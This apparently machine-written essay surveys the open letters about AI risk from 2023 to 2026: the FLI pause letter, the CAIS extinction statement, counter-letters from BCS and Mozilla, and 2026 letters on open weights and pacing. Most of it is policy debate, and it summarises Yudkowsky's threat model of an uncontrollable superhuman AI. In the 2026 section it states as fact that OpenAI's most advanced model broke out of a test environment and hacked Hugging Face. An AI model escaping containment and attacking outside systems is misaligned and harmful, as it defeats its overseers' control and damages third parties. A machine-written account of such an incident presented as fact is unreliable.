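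They next argued that dangerous AI was too far away to plan for. LeCun thought people mistook GPT-4's fluency for intelligence. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 22,000 years to read the text such a model learns from, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. No robot could yet clear a dinner table. He had no doubt that machines would surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, but he thought that trying to make such a machine safe before anyone had a design for it was like designing seat belts before there were cars. Ng imagined that reaching such machines would take 30 to 50 years and did not see what difference a six-month pause would make.

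FLI conceded that it might be wrong about the timing but thought the consequences too serious to ignore if it was right. In April 2023 both sides were guessing. Models have since gone so far beyond GPT-4 that Ng's figure of 50 years is hard to defend. LeCun's argument about design has held up better because it doesn't depend on a date. He believed that anyone clever enough to build a superintelligent system would also be clever enough to give it good objectives, and that machines would have no urge to dominate unless someone gave them one. The signatories couldn't prove him wrong. But developers couldn't explain their existing models, which had worried many of the signers, and that leaves little reason to be confident about stronger ones.

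Ng also attacked the letter's historical precedent. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, after halting some of that work, and FLI offered this as proof that a field can pause. Ng thought the biologists had been right because a virus can escape from a laboratory and no government can switch it off, whereas governments can order AI companies to shut down their servers. This is a good argument about a model that runs only on its owner's computers, but someone had leaked Meta's LLaMA a month earlier, and anyone could copy it. Shutting down Meta's servers would not have removed those copies, although FLI's pause would not have removed them either.

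His argument that the pause was unworkable was stronger. He thought companies in fierce competition would not stop voluntarily, and that a law forcing them to would be "terrible innovation policy". FLI answered that a shared public commitment would relieve the pressure on each company, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The first point explains how a pause might hold once everyone had agreed to it, but not how to get them to agree. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had only wanted to put his view on record (Fortune (2023)).

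In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), a short written version of his case, Ng thanked Emily Bender for her line-by-line analysis of the letter's hype and Narayanan for showing that people overstate dangers such as misinformation. They were allies only in opposing the letter, since Bender wanted regulation to restrain the companies, while Ng worried that fear would slow them down. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) also lists Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as opponents of the pause.

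### A milder letter for researchers

Researchers who found the pause letter too alarming had a more moderate alternative to LeCun's position. In April 2023, 19 current, former and incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, signed their own letter. They first described the benefits of AI, such as cancer screening and weather forecasts, then discussed errors, bias, lost privacy, criminal use and the effect on jobs. They did not mention extinction, loss of control or a pause.

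They asked governments to "insightfully regulate applications" and pay for scientists to study large models. They asked companies to give university researchers access to their systems and be open about their work on safety and fairness, and the AAAI to give these subjects more room at its conferences. None of this would have required a company to delay anything, and several of the signatories worked for large companies, among them Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. But most were academics, and one would expect a scientific society to ask for more research money and access whatever its members thought about extinction.

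The AAAI letter doesn't contradict FLI's pause letter, so its existence suggests that tone kept some people from signing FLI's. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, gave tone as his reason. He had signed none of the earlier open letters, but in October 2023 he signed a paper on managing extreme risks from AI, and told TIME that he preferred its cautious optimism to the letters' alarm.

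### Sam Altman's complaint

Altman, the head of OpenAI, could not dismiss the danger as science fiction, because he had written in February 2023 that his company would "operate as if these risks are existential". Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quoted that line alongside the critics' objections. In the letter, FLI also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to have independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth in computing power. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

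Speaking by video link at an MIT event in April, Altman said he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust (Fox News), but that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Digital Trends). He called it "sort of silly" because an early version said OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which he denied. His more serious point was that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 with "all sorts of safety issues", and that FLI had left these out (Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*). For example, the company had recently let GPT-4 browse the internet through a plug-in. He also thought the era of giant models was ending and that developers would improve models in other ways (Musto (2023), in *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*). If he was right, a limit on the size of training runs would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

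FLI's proposal to set the limit by training computation was a partial answer. Its April recommendations included an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much computation to train as the next largest model. FLI had to rely on an estimate because OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training computation, citing competition and safety. Without those figures, outsiders could hardly set a more exact limit.

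Altman's objection about plug-ins is still valid, and Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar point from the opposite direction. A pause in training would have left OpenAI free to connect GPT-4 to anything it liked. But while Altman said that safety standards must rise as models become more capable, he didn't propose a better place to pause or name a level at which his company would stop. He also had a commercial reason to object, since OpenAI was ahead and FLI had set the limit at OpenAI's newest model. His complaint about the letter's lack of detail is harder to take at face value because he later signed the extinction statement, which is 22 words long and, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed, hardly leaves room for more nuance.

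### Yudkowsky's refusal

Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent some 20 years trying to persuade the AI industry that superhuman machines could kill everyone, but he did not sign the letter. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that he had refrained because it was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little". He also said that he respected those who had signed and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing.

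He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people. Without that care, a system much cleverer than its makers would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would lose any contest with it as surely as a child playing chess against the best computer. Researchers might also cross the critical threshold without noticing. He thought that making such a system safe could easily take 30 years, and that the first serious mistake would leave no chance to correct it.

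Yudkowsky and LeCun disagreed most about whether people could learn from AI's failures. LeCun expected AI to become safe as cars had, with brakes and seat belts added after people saw what went wrong. Yudkowsky thought nobody would survive to make such fixes. If he is right, neither a six-month pause nor a gradual approach would help much.

He wanted instead an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre in another country by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Many readers took this as a call to use nuclear weapons. Two days later he explained that he had meant conventional strikes, even if the target country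 might have nuclear weapons. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

The letter was closer to Yudkowsky's position on duration than its reputation suggests. Six months was the minimum, and FLI wanted protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Its April recommendations described the pause as lasting until the labs had such protocols. Someone who believed that safety was decades away could read this as a request for a decades-long pause. James Koppel, who wanted a permanent pause, had signed the letter.

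In the forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay planned to sign as well, because an imperfect letter can still build momentum and common knowledge of what people think. That is a good reason to sign if the aim is to start a campaign, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about what the public would learn from the letter. He had heard that people new to the subject often said that perhaps nobody should build such machines, and he thought they deserved to know how bad things were, "and not be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it".

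Ng, Altman, Gebru, Bender and Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter, but their absence from the list of signatories doesn't show how much their reasons differed. If a company had announced in April 2023 that it was about to train a model larger than GPT-4, Ng would have looked forward to using it. Altman would have wanted careful safety work before its release, and would have been at least as concerned about what people built with it afterward. Gebru and Bender would have demanded to know whose data it contained, how much its workers earned and who would pay for the damage. Yudkowsky would have wanted governments to stop the training, by force if necessary.

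## The May 2023 extinction statement: why company leaders signed and Meta did not

Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky both signed the extinction statement two months after the pause letter, which Altman had found too vague and Yudkowsky far too weak. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, neither of whom had signed the pause letter, also signed. Leaders at Microsoft and Google had rejected a voluntary pause, according to KSL, but Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed the new statement. None of them had to change his mind about a pause to sign, because the statement didn't mention one.

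### How the sentence came about

David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist, first proposed the statement. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" it, according to openparliament.ca. Hendrycks credited him with the idea in a tweet that the Californian broadcaster KION reported on the day of release. CAIS wrote the text and collected the names.

Krueger told the committee that for most of his career extinction had been a taboo subject among AI researchers, who feared for their jobs if they raised it. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was also a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Vincent reported for the Australian broadcaster ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that CAIS had to persuade some of them to go public. This helps explain why CAIS started with Geoffrey Hinton and a few other eminent researchers, since an engineer at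 OpenAI or Google took less of a risk by signing below Hinton than by speaking up alone.

Hendrycks told Fortune that he kept the text short partly because "people might object to small details". He hoped policies would come later, once the statement had made people think about them.

CAIS may also have chosen its comparisons tactically. It compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war but not to climate change. Some early readers guessed that the organisers left climate change out because the comparison would annoy people on both the American left and right, though CAIS did not give this as its reason.

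### Who was on the list

On 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's release, the Center for AI Safety listed about 376 signatories. It labelled 161 of them "AI scientists" and nearly all the others "other notable figures". Hinton was listed first and Yoshua Bengio second. In its press release, the center counted three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but the third, Martin Hellman, won for cryptography.

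| Group | Names on 31 May 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI academics | About 100 | Bengio; Stuart Russell; Dawn Song, a computer security expert at Berkeley |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 38 | Hassabis; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; James Manyika, a senior vice-president of Google |
| OpenAI | 15 | Altman; Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist |
| Anthropic | 10 | Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, its president; four other co-founders |
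| Microsoft | 2 | Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, its chief technology and scientific officers |
| AI scientists at Chinese institutions | 3 | Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Philosophers | At least 20 | David Chalmers; Daniel Dennett |
| Specialists in pandemics, climate or nuclear matters | About 10 | Stephen Luby, who studies infectious diseases; the climate campaigner Bill McKibben; Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief |

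The first row also includes the three scientists in China. Counting the heads of two smaller companies, Inflection AI and Stability AI, 67 signatories, or fewer than one in five, worked for AI developers. The share was higher among those CAIS labelled AI scientists, at about a third.

CAIS called the signatories a "historic coalition" of AI experts, philosophers, lawyers, physicists and others. They did come from many fields, but some groups were tiny. Ten or so specialists are too few to represent what epidemiologists or arms control experts think about AI, and three scientists are too few to represent Chinese researchers. The list is much better evidence of what senior AI researchers in North America and Britain think, since most of the AI academics who signed worked there.

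CAIS also selected which signatures to publish, and it published some of them late. Some people who signed around the time of the release complained that their names had not appeared. A helper explained on the organisers' behalf that staff had to confirm each signature and decide whether the person was prominent enough, because the list would carry more authority if every name met a certain standard. The number of names displayed therefore doesn't show how many people signed, and the high proportion of professors is partly a result of the organisers' choices.

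The list had more than 500 names by September 2023, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*, and the Center for AI Safety showed about 690 by October 2024. The additions included Bill Gates, who had opposed the pause; the US congressman Ted Lieu; a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission; and researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance. Moshe Vardi, who had signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line of it, also signed.

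### Why Meta was missing

Nobody from Meta was on the list of 31 May. CAIS pointed this out in its press release, and reporters repeated it, including some at The Decoder, a German site that covers AI. Amazon, Apple and Nvidia had no one on the list either, but CAIS did not mention them. Meta stood out because it was training its own large language models and because its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

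LeCun declined to sign. He replied on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet. He had opposed the pause on similar grounds, and they applied more strongly to the extinction statement. He could have accepted that AI might one day be dangerous and still refused to rank it with nuclear weapons, which already existed.

His opinion does not explain why others at Meta, which employed many AI researchers, did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, had dismissed doomsday talk about AI as irresponsible in 2017, so the two people with the most influence over Meta's position were both sceptics. Meta staff who signed would have been contradicting their bosses, while staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign knowing that their chief executives had done so.

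Meta also had a commercial reason not to sign. The Decoder noted that Meta followed an open-source policy and was behind the LLaMA models. A government that feared extinction might want to restrict powerful models that anyone can copy, since no one can recall them, and such a rule would hurt Meta more than OpenAI. But Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed even though his company had built its reputation on image models that people could download.

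By October 2024, two Meta employees had signed: Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist, and Angie French, a director of marketing science. If Meta had a rule against signing, it did not stop them, but none of Meta's leaders had signed. The simplest explanation is that the leaders disagreed with the statement, and that their disagreement happened to suit the business. CAIS wrote that they "have not signed", which leaves open whether anyone asked them.

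### The other absences

Few critics who focus on AI's present harms signed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were not on the list of signatories in May 2023 or in October 2024. Bender wrote that people should worry about "the real harms" companies were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported the complaints about labour and data that critics had made in March, and another that AI's use of resources damages the climate.

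Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had objected to FLI's use of her research in the pause letter, was an exception and signed the extinction statement within a day of its release. Her two positions were consistent because CAIS had not specified how AI might cause extinction. The statement would cover a nuclear war that an AI system with fairly limited abilities helped to start.

Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the two most famous signers of the pause letter, were not on the list on launch day and had still not been added by October 2024. Musk's absence is weak evidence of his opinion, because he founded the AI company xAI in July 2023 and took on Hendrycks as its safety adviser. Time reported that Musk had agreed with Hendrycks that "we should not try to win the extinction race". Two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, later joined the list. Wozniak had talked mostly about bad actors and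 accountability when he defended the pause, so a statement purely about extinction might have appealed to him less, but he may never have received it. Gary Marcus was also missing, although he had signed the pause letter and had just asked the US Senate for more regulation.

### Did company leaders sign to help their companies?

Many critics doubted that people racing to build AI could be sincere about its dangers. They accused the leaders of advertising their products and of trying to steer regulation.

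The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported two skeptical explanations for the executives' warnings. Its columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that for someone in Altman's position, apocalyptic talk "serves your marketing strategy", because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a link with the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had once made similar calls and was then included when governments wrote the rules.

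The statement's brevity attracted many signatories, but it also made critics suspicious. In Fortune, David Meyer thought it must have helped win over Altman and Amodei, since they could talk up their technology without agreeing to anything that would limit them. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the journalist Natasha Lomas, who pointed out that a pause would have put OpenAI's lead at risk, whereas this statement only asked policymakers to reduce a danger. She was right about the effect of a pause, since FLI had proposed halting the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model.

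The charge that the warnings were advertising fits poorly with the dates. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He and his partners founded OpenAI that December, and ChatGPT was more than seven years away. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, when DeepMind was a small start-up with nothing to sell. Neither man can have invented the fear to promote a chatbot. Voicing it may also have been good publicity by 2023, but they could benefit from that and still believe what they said.

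The charge about regulation is better supported, at least against Altman. In May 2023 he, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss AI rules. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the risks justified government action, and he supported licences for the makers of the most capable models. He and two colleagues also proposed an international agency for AI, modelled on the one that monitors nuclear energy. Yet that same month he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then backed down, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). He was more comfortable with rules for powerful future systems than with a law that would cover products he already sold.

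Someone who sincerely believed that future systems were the dangerous ones might take the same position. The leaders' responses to actual limits are more informative than their signatures. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, saying such rules should come from the federal government. Google also opposed it, while Anthropic, after winning some changes, judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In May 2025 Altman argued before the Senate against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model, which is hard to reconcile with his support for licences two years earlier. All three companies continued to train larger models, and none of their chief executives signed the 2025 superintelligence statement.

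This record suggests that Altman's enthusiasm for regulation depended on the regulation and the political climate, but it doesn't show that he was lying about extinction. It also fits the cartel theory rather badly, because a leader who wanted licences to keep out competitors would have had good reason to keep asking for them. Mostaque and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the young company Inflection AI, also signed, although costly rules would have been a heavier burden for their companies than for Google.

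Others inside the companies had less to gain. Most of the signatories from Google and OpenAI were researchers and engineers who did not set company policy, although many would have owned shares. Jan Leike's signature is difficult to read as advertising. He led a safety team at OpenAI when he signed, and he resigned a year later, saying publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products.

More than 300 of the 376 people on the first list did not work for an AI developer. The philosophers and physicists among them had no AI products to sell, but most also had no special knowledge of AI. The hundred or so AI academics are better evidence, because they understood the technology and stood to gain much less from it than Altman did. Gebru and her co-authors had already complained that many academics depended on Silicon Valley for money, and that would apply to some of these people. Hinton, by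 contrast, had given up his job at Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers, which critics accused others of warning about for profit.

Kantrowitz also complained that nobody could tell who paid for CAIS, and the Los Angeles Times got no immediate answer when it asked. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had disclosed a grant of about $5 million to CAIS in 2022. Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, but Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and both he and the foundation's co-chief executive signed the statement. Hendrycks's later post at xAI also raises a question about independence, though he told Time that he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares to avoid a conflict of interest. These ties make the organisers less independent of the industry than readers of the press release would have supposed, but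 they cannot explain why professors in Toronto or Johannesburg signed.

### Ng's objection and Hendrycks's reply

Andrew Ng responded to the statement on Twitter by listing what he saw as threats to the survival of much of humanity: the next pandemic, climate change and another asteroid. He wrote that AI would be a key part of the solution, and argued that anyone who wanted humanity to thrive for another thousand years should therefore want AI to develop faster.

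AI may well help researchers design vaccines or spot asteroids, but Ng gave no reason to think that this would reduce the risk of extinction by more than AI itself would add to it. Asteroids big enough to threaten humanity strike so rarely that speeding up AI by a few years would hardly change the odds. Pandemics are a better example for him, though the same knowledge of biology that speeds up a vaccine could help someone make a pathogen. CAIS counted AI-designed chemical weapons among its eight categories of AI risk. Ng's conclusion follows if AI itself poses almost no danger of extinction, but the signatories disagreed with him about that.

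Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, was blunter, telling her followers that the extinction claim was "BS" and that the world had "real, existing risks: global warming and nuclear weapons". The critics focused on present harms wanted attention for different problems, but they shared her worry that a speculative danger would draw attention away from real ones.

Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that the statement did not prevent anyone from dealing with biased algorithms or misinformation. A week later, in its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety argued that some measures would help with both present harms and extinction risk. It took its examples from the AI Now Institute, whose managing director had accused FLI of distracting people from present harms. Legal liability for the damage their systems cause would make developers pay for copyright infringement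 and for helping someone make a chemical weapon. A rule that people must be able to override automated decisions would help against both biased systems and systems pursuing goals of their own.

This is a good answer to the claim that the two causes are incompatible, but a weaker one to the complaint about attention, because this statement was about extinction alone and the British prime minister responded to it. Rishi Sunak said his government was "looking very carefully at this".

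McKibben had spent decades campaigning on the climate, so he had more reason than most to worry that AI would draw attention away from it. When Fortune asked why he had signed, he said that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges". He did not seem to think that concern about AI would reduce concern about the climate.

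### Bruce Schneier reads the sentence again

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, signed the statement before its release, then was surprised to learn from the press coverage that he had endorsed something he didn't believe. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote two days after the release, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He thought the risk was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, which deserved serious attention but not panic, and he had taken the statement to mean that.

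Schneier had read the sentence as a comparison. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI seemed to him to be in the same category, and he thought society could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, a standard he called "a really low bar". He wrote that, in hindsight, he should have focused on the word "extinction".

Schneier's reading is strained, because it overlooks that the words "risk of extinction from AI" assume such a risk exists. But the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war encouraged his reading. Neither would necessarily kill everyone, so a reader could easily think the statement was only comparing very large disasters. Hendrycks had shortened the text so that people could not object to small details.

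He also quoted with approval a reply to the statement, written by Narayanan, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the philosopher Seth Lazar, who had himself signed the pause letter. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance that no one could foresee. If so, they argued, people should give more weight to urgent problems, such as inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments and corporations. But some of the most prominent signatories thought otherwise. Hinton had believed that machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did by the time he signed.

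Schneier ended his post by telling himself to stop signing group statements. He did not say that he had asked CAIS to remove his name, and it was still on the list in October 2024. Yudkowsky, who was also on the list, had signed the same 22-word statement because he expected AI to kill everyone.

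## The rival statements: professional bodies and defenders of open models

In June 2023 Bruce Schneier told himself to stop signing group statements, but five months later he signed one in favour of open AI models, hosted by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Arvind Narayanan, who had all publicly criticised the earlier warnings, signed it too. In the summer of 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, had gathered more than 1,300 signatures for a letter denying that AI was an existential threat. These lists are evidence of what people who rejected the warnings wanted instead, which readers could not learn from their absence from the other lists.

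### The British Computer Society's letter

BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, has around 70,000 members. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the release of the extinction statement, it began inviting signatures to an open letter, which it published on 18 July, the day before Fortune (2023) reported on it. The letter appealed to industry and to the British government, which was preparing to host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn.

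BCS opened its three-sentence statement by claiming that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and predicted that AI would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". It wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for people who work on AI, backed by a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation".

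BCS wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI but not the technology itself, a position close to LeCun's distinction between products and research. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI, to standards that other countries would recognise. BCS awards professional qualifications in computing, and a licensing rule would have made them more valuable. Critics had suspected Sam Altman of similar self-interest when he asked for licences.

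The letter contains no argument for its opening claim. Parmar said that the signatories did not expect AI to grow up like the Terminator or to end in "evil robot overlords", but none of the warnings had mentioned robots. In a separate paper, a group of BCS fellows argued against a pause, writing that some countries and organisations would ignore it and that bad actors would gain an advantage. Someone who feared extinction could accept this as a reason to think a pause would fail. They could also accept everything in the letter after its opening claim, since BCS did not say what would happen if people got the critical decisions wrong.

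By 14 July, 1,374 people had signed, but BCS published only a few dozen names, all of people who had agreed to be listed. The list in BCS's *The future of AI* begins with Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs an organisation that encourages girls into science, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. A few had spent their careers on AI, such as Alan Bundy, who works on automated reasoning at Edinburgh. Others were consultants, software testers, a health service manager and the head of a think tank. About a dozen held posts at BCS or belonged to its committees, and nobody listed a frontier AI company as their employer.

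The BBC's headline, *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, therefore describes the signatories generously. Many were experts in computing, but fewer in AI, and outsiders can't check most of the names. The letter also didn't settle what the British computing profession thought. At least two BCS fellows, Nicholas Taylor of Heriot-Watt University and the AI ethicist Nell Watson, appear among the pause letter's early signatories in *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blogger's copy of the list.

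### Mozilla's statement on openness

The statement that Schneier signed came out at the end of October 2023, the same week as the British summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called that week "an important moment" in the debate. Governments were starting to write rules for the most capable models, and companies that gave their models away had reason to fear those rules.

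Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* asked the world to "embrace openness, transparency, and broad access" and called this a "global priority", the phrase the Center for AI Safety had used about the risk of extinction. The statement named no law to be passed or stopped. Mozilla displays the names of 82 signatories and gives a total of 1,821.

The signatories accepted that criminals can abuse open models and that careless developers can deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary technology. They also said that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer, and warned that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power and hurt competition. They thought openness would help independent researchers study AI, regulators monitor large systems, and new companies enter the market.

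Their argument from experience is strongest for flaws that someone can repair. When a volunteer finds a hole in an open-source program, its maintainers can publish a fix and most users will install it. Someone who has downloaded an AI model to misuse it has no reason to install a fix. The signatories did not discuss this difference. They also attacked a position that is easy to reject, that tight proprietary control is "the only path" to safety. Neither FLI nor the Center for AI Safety had proposed such control in its statement.

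### An alliance of optimists and critics

The signatories disagreed about a great deal. They included LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, three people from Mistral, a French company that also released its models for others to use, and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ng signed as the head of his investment fund. In *Existential Risk?*, his reply to the extinction statement, he had written that he respected some of the scientists behind it but did not understand their fear.

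The same list includes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which had called for new antitrust laws in its programme that August, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI. Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, who study the harm that AI systems do, also signed, as did civil liberties lawyers, the digital ministers of France and Taiwan, and the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. Eight of the 82 signatories worked for Mozilla or held a fellowship there.

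Both groups feared that a few companies would control AI and that badly designed rules would help them do so. Beyond that, they wanted openness for different purposes. Signatories did not give individual reasons, but several had explained their views elsewhere. LeCun wanted governments to leave research alone. A start-up such as Mistral needed the freedom to publish models without first satisfying a regulator. Narayanan wanted outside researchers to be able to look for flaws. Mozilla's *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* argued for "structural changes that tackle the root causes of today's AI harms".

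These purposes require a company to open different things. Anyone who downloads a model can run it and alter it, which is what a start-up needs. But the download does not show whose writing the company used for training or what it paid the people who filtered the data, which were among the things present-harms critics most wanted to know. The signatories wrote of a "spectrum of approaches" from open source to open science, so each group could interpret "open" in its own way.

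Liability would have divided them further. The AI Now Institute wanted companies to answer for what their generative AI produced. A company that gives a model away cannot supervise the people who use it, so strict rules on liability could make giving models away very risky. Meta was useful to the critics as an opponent of closed models, but it was also one of the large companies whose power they wanted to reduce. The signatories acknowledged "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", the subject of most of the policy questions.

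Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Kapoor are not among the 82. Nothing suggests that they refused, and Kapoor's regular co-author signed.

The alliance stayed together at least once as it moved towards a specific demand. In March 2024 Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group whose president had signed the 2023 statement, published a joint letter during a US Commerce Department consultation. They urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models.

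### The 2026 open-weights letter

By July 2026 the dispute had become more urgent and more commercial. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which performed at the level of the frontier companies' models and had open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run the trained model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reports then emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Twenty-five companies and groups published a letter defending open weights four days later, on 24 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to promote the letter.

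Nvidia's signed statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) did not mention China. It compared open models with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet, and argued that they make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It asked for computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". It also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accepted that companies could object to unlawful copying.

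Unlike Mozilla's signatories, they admitted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answered that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can fail too. An incident that month supported the second point. OpenAI's most advanced model had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and signed the letter. But the same incident shows what a capable model can do even when its developer is trying to contain it. The argument about defenders works better for software, which people can patch, than for biological weapons, which the letter doesn't discuss.

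Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz, the Linux Foundation and Mozilla all signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) at its launch, and all had people on the 2023 list. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also had people on the 2023 list, but none of the four had joined the new letter by 3 August 2026, when it listed more than 270 organisations. They may not have been asked. They would also have found less to like in the new letter, which kept the argument about competition but dropped the one about helping regulators to monitor large systems. It also appealed to American leadership, and its signatories included Palantir, which supplies software to the US military.

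OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these three led the market for closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. That explanation soon looked incomplete, because OpenAI and Google had both signed by 3 August. Signing committed them to little, since it did not oblige them to release any weights. Nvidia had its own interest in open models, because people who run downloaded models need chips.

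Anthropic declined to sign the letter. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the company published its own position three days after the letter, stating that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Such a ban was what the letter's signatories feared most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments having better models than America's. He wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that he also wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips.

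### Companies that backed both July letters

On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, employees of the frontier companies published the pacing statement, which asked the US government to help create tools for slowing AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The employee figures below come from akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

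| Company | Open-weights letter | Company endorsed the pacing statement? | Employees who signed the pacing statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed after the launch | Yes | 330 |
| Google | Signed after the launch | No endorsement reported | 191 |
| Meta | Signed at the launch | No endorsement reported | 62 |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Yes | 533 |

Of these four, only OpenAI formally backed both. Its position is consistent in principle, because a government could leave published models alone and still prepare to slow the training of new ones. In practice the two aims could conflict. If a very capable model were already available to download, anyone with enough computing power could use it to speed up AI research, and measures to slow the frontier companies would not apply to them.

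A company's signature is also poor evidence of what its staff think. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing statement on the day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Microsoft organised the open-weights letter, although two of its senior executives had signed the extinction statement.

### People on both sides

The published names include four people who signed both a warning and one of the 2023 rival statements. BCS withheld most of its list, so the total is unknown.

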